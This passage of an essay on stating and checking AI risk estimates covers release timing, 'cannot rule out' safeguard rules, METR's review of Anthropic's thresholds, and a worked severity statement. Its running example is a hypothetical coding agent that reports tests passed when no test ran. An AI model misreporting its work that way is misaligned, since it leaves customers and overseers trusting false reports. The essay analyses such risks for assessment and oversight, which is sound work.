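The first term is the benefit lost by waiting. The second is the expected loss from publishing if the risk turns out to be low, and the third is the remaining benefit lost by keeping the weights private if the risk turns out to be high. For the assessor already sure of 0.4%, waiting would mean a loss of 0.9, so the company should publish now. Uncertainty about the risk therefore justifies the delay here, even though the mean risk is below the threshold. If the company could withdraw the model later, releasing it and testing at the same time might be better.

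Some people think a final choice should depend on more than the mean. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser give the example of a jury, which is supposed to have reliable evidence before it convicts someone, even if guilt is probable. Officials might likewise hesitate to start a war because of a probability based on poor sources.

This argument is harder to apply to AI because it depends on which choice needs to be justified, and the assessor's confidence can't settle that. Weak evidence favours release if a company needs reliable evidence before it restricts a model, but it favours restriction if the company needs reliable evidence before it releases one.

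### "Cannot rule out" as a rule

AI developers have sometimes put that burden on themselves. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 safeguards, which are intended to make a model harder to steal and harder to misuse for weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that the model was capable enough to require them, but it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI took a similar step two months later when it rated ChatGPT agent "High" in biology and chemistry.

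The companies didn't apply this reasoning to every danger. METR (2025) says the material it received for its review of Anthropic's pilot report included internal evidence that Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 did not exceed ASL-4, a higher threshold for autonomy. Anthropic could therefore be uncertain whether a model had crossed one threshold while judging the same model to be safely below another.

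A "cannot rule out" standard improves incentives. If a developer must apply safeguards until it has evidence that they are unnecessary, it can't avoid them by testing less. This discourages "risk hacking", in which a provider collects little data and reports that it has seen no harm.

The rule also makes sense when safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they would prevent. Suppose the burden is 1 unit, and going without safeguards when the model has the dangerous capability would do 20 units of harm. The company should apply them if there is more than a 5% chance that the model has the capability. If the harm were 200 units, the threshold would be 0.5%. In either case, it would be a mistake to wait until the company thought the model more likely than not to have the capability.

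But the phrase doesn't specify how low a probability must be to count as ruled out. One developer may set the threshold at 10% and another at 0.1%, and both can claim to follow the rule. If the standard is certainty, no test can meet it, and developers will have to apply the safeguards to every model. The problem gets worse as models improve, because an evaluation can't exclude much once a model passes every task in it.

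A stricter critic could object to the rule itself because it resembles the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against a possible harm even when the evidence is uncertain. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that this principle is incoherent, according to *Terrible Ifs*, Benjamin Friedman's review of Sunstein's work. Money spent on one danger isn't available for others, and a precaution can create new dangers. For example, a filter that blocks questions about viruses might obstruct a scientist developing a vaccine.

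This objection is much stronger against a ban than against a modest safeguard. A developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability might reasonably add monitoring for a few months, but would need a better estimate before withholding a useful model for years. It should therefore publish the probability above which it applies a safeguard, and explain how that figure depends on how burdensome the safeguard is. If it wrote "We think there is a 10% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, and we apply these safeguards above 5%", outsiders could dispute both figures.

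### METR and the early-warning threshold

METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic shows why whether a model has crossed a threshold and how much risk it poses need separate estimates. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from automated research were low for the models Anthropic had on July 15, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

These judgments are compatible because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. If METR had dismissed the threshold because the risk was low, that would have defeated its purpose.

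The dispute about Anthropic's speed of research also shows that a verdict can hide how close an estimate is to the threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

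METR's own estimate was also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main finding that capabilities were progressing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR thought most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. This isn't quite the same quantity as the one in Anthropic's report, but the interval is too wide to confirm or rule out a factor of two.

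Someone who read only the public phrase might think that Anthropic had measured the speed-up and found it safely below two. The estimate and its range would leave them much better informed for a decision that depends on whether the speed-up has reached two, because they show that a slightly different method could have put it above two.

METR's "plausible" has a similar weakness. Suppose that crossing the early-warning threshold should lead to extra security work, and that skipping this work when it was needed would be five times as bad as the burden of doing it. Anthropic should then begin the work if the chance that it has crossed the threshold is above 20%. "Plausible" could mean 10% or 60%, so the company can't use it to decide whether to begin. METR may have had good reasons not to give a figure, since much of the evidence had several possible interpretations, but it could still have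 said whether it thought the chance was above or below 20%.

### Building resilience without a probability

Some specialists think governments should rely less on such estimates. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, an article hosted by the OECD, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) argue that many emerging AI risks are hard to estimate with confidence. There is little historical evidence, models change quickly, and their behaviour in tests doesn't always predict their behaviour in use. For example, people may know that AI can help with certain cyber tasks without being able to say how much more frequent or severe cyberattacks will become across an economy.

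Waiting for better estimates is also risky, because conclusive evidence may arrive too late to prevent harm. Meanwhile, adoption is growing. The article cites OECD figures showing that 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% in 2023.

Régis and colleagues present an approach from a guide for policymakers developed with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Governments would concentrate on making society better able to withstand harms rather than on predicting them. They would reduce vulnerabilities, stop harm from spreading and stay able to change course as they learn more.

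Richard Danzig gives national security planners similar advice in a monograph summarised on the Alexander Hamilton Society's *Driving in the Dark* page. He argues that they should expect their predictions to fail, and that they should prepare for several possible futures and favour flexible systems that respond quickly, rather than try to perfect long-term forecasts.

This approach is attractive when one measure protects against many dangers. Suppose offline copies of a hospital's records cost 1 unit, and losing the records would cost 20. The copies are worthwhile if the total chance of losing the records is above 5%. The hospital doesn't need to know how much of that chance comes from a faulty coding agent, an AI-assisted ransomware attack or an ordinary hardware failure, so it can make a good decision even if its estimate of the risk from AI is very poor.

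But the hospital still needs some idea of the total. Resilience costs money, and a government that can't fund every measure has to decide which vulnerabilities matter most. If it refuses to estimate probabilities, it will probably rely on unstated ones. The tournament study is also some evidence against the strongest form of the argument, since people could make useful numerical forecasts about messy political events. But those forecasts covered only the next few months, so they don't show that anyone can usefully forecast the long-term risks that most concern Régis and colleagues.

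Resilience also offers less protection against harms that leave no chance to recover. Backups and emergency plans can limit the damage from a cyberattack, but they would be little use after a catastrophe that killed most people. For such risks, governments have to rely more on prevention, and therefore on some judgment of how likely the catastrophe is.

An assessor can combine the two approaches by starting from the decision. A government could work out the probability of a cyberattack above which a defence would be worth its cost, then ask experts whether the true probability is higher, rather than asking them for an exact figure. If the threshold is 0.5% and the experts' estimates run from 1% to 10%, the government can pay for the defence even though the experts disagree by a factor of ten.

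## Writing the statement and checking it later

After finishing the estimates, the company has to publish them in a form that busy people will read and that somebody can check a year later. The closest existing model is ODNI's standard for US intelligence analysts. Besides its rules on likelihood and confidence, ODNI tells analysts to put the main message first, state the assumptions an argument depends on, and explain what would follow if those assumptions were wrong.

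Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) give more detailed advice on wording in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the EU. They say that the evidence was limited and that some of their advice comes from their own reasoning.

### A weak statement and a full one

Suppose the company's first draft for the coding agent reads "moderate severity; serious harm is unlikely". A full statement, with invented numbers, might look like this.

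| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The agent reports that tests passed when the log shows no test run. |
| Setting | Version 1 with default settings, which recommend human review of the agent's code but don't enforce it. A typical customer runs 1,000 sessions a year. |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Severity level | Minor. For most customers, the worst false report of the year will cost at most one working day. |
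| Spread over levels | Worst harm expected among 10,000 customers: negligible for 2,500, minor for 6,900, substantial for 580, and severe or catastrophic for 16 (rounded). |
| Likelihood of severe harm | 16 in 10,000 customers will have an outage costing more than $1 million (mean estimate; the median is 10). The assessors are 90% certain that the figure is between 2 and 50. On the IPCC's scale this is "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%). |
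| Confidence | Moderate for the rate of false reports, because the trial found only six and used tidy projects. Low for severe outages, because nobody knows how many customers will review the code. |
| Disagreement | The five assessors' estimates for severe harm were 5, 8, 12, 20 and 35 in 10,000. The assessor who said 35 expects many customers to switch off review. |
| What would change the rating | False reports in more than 10% of sampled sessions, or more than a quarter of customers switching off review |
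| Who decided | The assessors gave their estimates privately. The head of safety chose the level on 4 December 2026, before the sales team saw the draft. |

The word "moderate" had to be removed because it isn't a level on the company's scale. The draft also didn't specify whether the rating was for one false report or a year of them. The full version rates the worst harm to one customer in a year. "Minor" describes the harm most customers will experience, and the spread shows that about 6% will experience worse.

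The revised statement replaces "serious harm" with an outage costing more than $1 million, which somebody can look up in a customer's accounts. It also gives a number instead of "unlikely", which on the IPCC's scale could mean as many as 3,300 in 10,000 customers, about 200 times the mean estimate.

The statement uses a frequency for the outages and a percentage for the assessors' certainty. Hart and colleagues recommend this because readers easily confuse two percentages in one sentence. They also want every range stated with its probability, and they prefer the phrase "central estimate" to "best estimate".

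The number comes before the word because English readers interpret the pair more consistently in that order. The choice of scale also matters. On EFSA's scale, any probability below 1% is "almost impossible". That would be a poor description here because, if the company has 400 customers, the chance that at least one has a severe outage during the year is about 38%, allowing for the width of the range.

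Confidence has its own field because assessors often leave it out. Wilson and colleagues reviewed 28 sets of results from fairness tests of AI hiring tools and found that 21 gave a single figure with no indication of how much it might vary.

The last field addresses something that has been unclear to readers of official forecasts. The Bank of England used to describe its economic forecasts as the "best collective judgement" of its interest-rate committee. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, found the term undefined, according to *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at BoE*. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) now describes the forecasts as projections that a majority of the committee considers reasonable baselines.

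The committee's decisions are easier to interpret because it publishes the votes. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) records that the committee held interest rates by 5 votes to 4 in February 2026, so readers know that one changed vote would have reversed the decision. The five estimates in the company's statement similarly help readers interpret its severity rating.

An executive may read only two sentences, which is enough for the number and the confidence:

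> We expect 16 in 10,000 customers to have an outage costing more than $1 million in 2027 because of a false test report, and we are 90% certain that the figure is between 2 and 50. We have low confidence in this estimate because we don't know how many customers will review the agent's code.

### Recording a change

ODNI requires analysts to say whether a judgment differs from earlier published ones and which new information or reasoning changed it. A change in a severity rating needs a little more explanation, because the same change of label can have quite different causes. Suppose the company has promised to enforce human review if its mean estimate for severe outages rises above 20 in 10,000. Either of these revisions would require it to enforce that review.

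| Statement | Median | 90% range | Mean | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 2 to 50 | 16 | |
| Revision A | 17 | 3 to 85 | 27 | Customers had more outages than expected. |
| Revision B | 10 | 1 to 100 | 27 | The trial's logs turned out to be incomplete. |

In revision A, new evidence of harm moves the whole range up. In revision B, the median stays the same, and the mean rises only because the range is wider. The company should fix the agent after revision A and its logs after revision B.

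If both things happen at once, the assessors can publish an intermediate estimate, calculated with the new outages but still assuming that the logs are reliable. If the company changes a definition, for example by counting outages above $500,000 as severe, it should also recalculate the old estimate under the new definition so that readers don't mistake the change in definition for a rise in risk.

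Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, warns that basing each forecast on the previous one, with minor adjustments, can hide faults in the underlying model. Small revisions to a severity rating carry a similar risk. The company could guard against it by having one assessor a year rate the agent without seeing the last rating.

### Predictions that somebody can score

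The main estimate will take a year to check, and one or two outages won't reveal much about it. The company can therefore attach predictions that resolve sooner:

- Between 0.3% and 10% of 2,000 randomly sampled customer sessions from January to March 2027 will contain a false test report (80% certain).
- More than a quarter of customers will have switched off review by 31 March (30% chance).
- At least one of the first 400 customers will have a severe outage caused by a false test report by 30 June (24% chance).

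Someone outside the assessment team should determine the outcome of each prediction by a fixed date. The company can then include the two probabilities in the assessors' Brier scores and add the range to the record of how often their 80% ranges contain the answer. The first two predictions are the most useful because they concern what made the assessors unsure.

The assessors also have to write down each prediction's conditions in advance, or they could excuse any miss by blaming events. Taylor, in *Central reservations*, a Bank of England speech, calls conditional forecasts "what-if" exercises, which can justifiably miss if their conditions don't hold. For example, the assessors should state that if the company replaces the agent with a new version in February, the first prediction covers only the sessions before the change.

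The Bank of England has shown how to evaluate forecasts fairly after a large error. UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank's forecasts from mid-2021. Its staff estimated that later rises in energy prices explained about half of the error and other global factors most of the rest. They also compared the Bank's record with those of outside forecasters and several statistical models, using only the data available at the time. None would have done better over the past decade. A separate evaluation, *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), also found the inflation forecasts accurate compared with common benchmarks.

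The Bank's staff did find faults that shocks couldn't explain. The Bank had predicted too much unemployment since 2015, and after 2022 its medium-term inflation forecasts were repeatedly too low. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest a problem with the method. The company could look for the same pattern in its own forecasts and use a simple forecast as its benchmark, namely that customers will see the same 3% as the trial.

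### What an outside reviewer needs

Alongside its evaluation, the Bank released its code and a technical paper, Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026), *Learning from forecast errors*, so that outsiders could examine the method. To repeat the judgment about the coding agent, a reviewer would need:

- the exact version of the agent and its settings
- the 200 logs, the rubric, and each grader's original grades
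- the questions put to the assessors and the evidence they had on that date
- each assessor's estimates and reasons
- the formula and code that combined the estimates

The reviewer should reach a rating before seeing the company's. If the two ratings differ, the records will show whether the reviewer graded the logs differently or made a different guess about customers. Logs often contain private code, so the reviewer may have to work inside the company, in which case few others will be able to repeat the review.

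*The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) describes how US intelligence agencies review finished reports. Two raters assess a report against the official standards, add written comments and agree on a score. A third rater checks the result, which goes into a database. This procedure tests how well analysts explained themselves, so the company would still need to score its assessors' predictions to find out whether they were right.

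### Blame and commercial pressure

A clear number can be embarrassing. If a customer sues after an outage, the estimate of 16 in 10,000 could help show that the company knew about the danger, so its lawyers may prefer "unlikely". ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments to lower the risk of being wrong, but an instruction does little to change the incentive to be vague. In a history published by the CIA, Richard Helms, the agency's director in the early 1970s, accepts that agencies had failed to acknowledge uncertainty, but adds that "consumers seldom show gratitude" for such admissions.

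In European food regulation, EFSA assesses a risk and the European Commission decides what to do about it. This reduces the pressure on assessors, because a scientist who gives a probability doesn't also have to defend a ban. EFSA's experts are also open about using judgment. In the *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring* of atypical scrapie, a sheep and goat disease, they explain that the working group agreed its probability ranges by consensus and did not calculate them precisely.

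A company can only partly copy the division of labour, because the same employer pays the assessors, makes the decision and faces the lawsuit. Consensus also spreads the blame but hides dissent, and neither practice protects a company in court.

Commercial pressure to use reassuring words has a parallel in the military. Analysts at US Central Command alleged that their leaders played down or changed reports that questioned the campaign against ISIS. According to BuzzFeed News' *Pentagon Report*, the Pentagon's inspector general found no systematic or intentional distortion but concluded that the command's practices should have been better.

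One remedy is an ombuds, an official who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. ODNI's ombuds has no other job and usually keeps complaints confidential. But DoD OIG's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) examined four military intelligence organisations and found that in all four the ombuds did the work on top of another job.

A developer's ombuds would also depend on the company for a salary. As a further safeguard, the company could give the assessors' draft to an outside reviewer before the sales team sees it. The reviewer would then know if someone changed "16 in 10,000" to "unlikely".

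### Missing text and missing ranges

Developers have real secrets to protect, so they will leave some evidence out of the published statement. US government reports show readers where text has been removed. In the DoD OIG report, every paragraph carries a marking, which stays in place when the censor removes the text. Readers often can't tell how much the missing material matters, though. For example, the report's table of how many intelligence products each organisation reviewed has a title and a source note but no figures.

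A developer could mark withheld evidence in the same way and say whether it raised or lowered the rating. Readers would still have to trust the developer on this unless an outside reviewer had seen the evidence.

Even when the company publishes a range, people may quote the number alone. Hart and colleagues recommend layers of detail for different readers, with the same degree of certainty in each, including the headline. The Bank of England's experience suggests that a separate chart isn't enough. The Bank used fan charts to show the probabilities around its forecasts. MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* reports that Bernanke found the charts had weak conceptual foundations and received little public attention, and told the Bank to eliminate them.

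He recommended publishing alternative scenarios beside the central forecast. The company could write that it expects severe outages at 8 in 10,000 customers if nearly all of them review the code, and at 35 in 10,000 if many don't. Two scenarios are harder to reduce to one number, but a salesperson can still quote only the better one, and a critic only the worse one. Putting the range in the same sentence as the estimate is still the best protection against selective quotation, although a journalist can quote only part of the sentence.

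### Whether staff follow the rules

Even a good template helps little if assessors ignore it. Dhami found that intelligence analysts use many different words for uncertainty, don't use some of the official phrases, and may use others with meanings that differ from the official ones. A commentator in The Cipher Brief argues that analysts seldom apply the US scale because it is restrictive and cumbersome, especially in a quick email or phone call.

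New assessors also need training in the official meanings. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, tested 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets without giving them the definitions. The participants' median for "remote chance" was 30%, but the midpoint of the term's range on the British scale it came from is 2.5%.

Training and reviews are easy to drop when an organisation is under strain. During the COVID-19 pandemic, new analysts at the four organisations that DoD OIG examined missed training in the standards. One of the four, US Cyber Command, had no formal rule requiring it to review its finished reports. It stopped reviewing them in March 2020 and had not resumed three years later.

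Repeating the guidance has not worked well either. The National Intelligence University paper suggests that agencies test any new guidance on confidence levels before adopting it, and accept that the test might fail. EFSA ran a trial of its rules for analysing uncertainty. EFSA's *New uncertainty approach to make advice 'more transparent and robust'* reports that some areas, such as plant health, already analysed uncertainty explicitly and officials there found it helpful, while other areas needed approaches tailored to their work. EFSA then introduced the rules in its general scientific work and left regulated products, such as pesticides, until later.

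EFSA also allows exceptions in routine assessments. If the standard procedure already includes a safety margin for the usual uncertainties, the experts can just report "no health concern". A developer could use a short form for routine ratings too, provided that it publishes the standard procedure and uses the full statement for unusual cases.

The company could try the template on a few ratings, then have outsiders check a random sample of its statements every year. The outsiders would easily spot a missing range or date, but unless they read the reasons, they would find it harder to catch an assessor who enters "moderate" confidence every time, as many US analysts seem to do.
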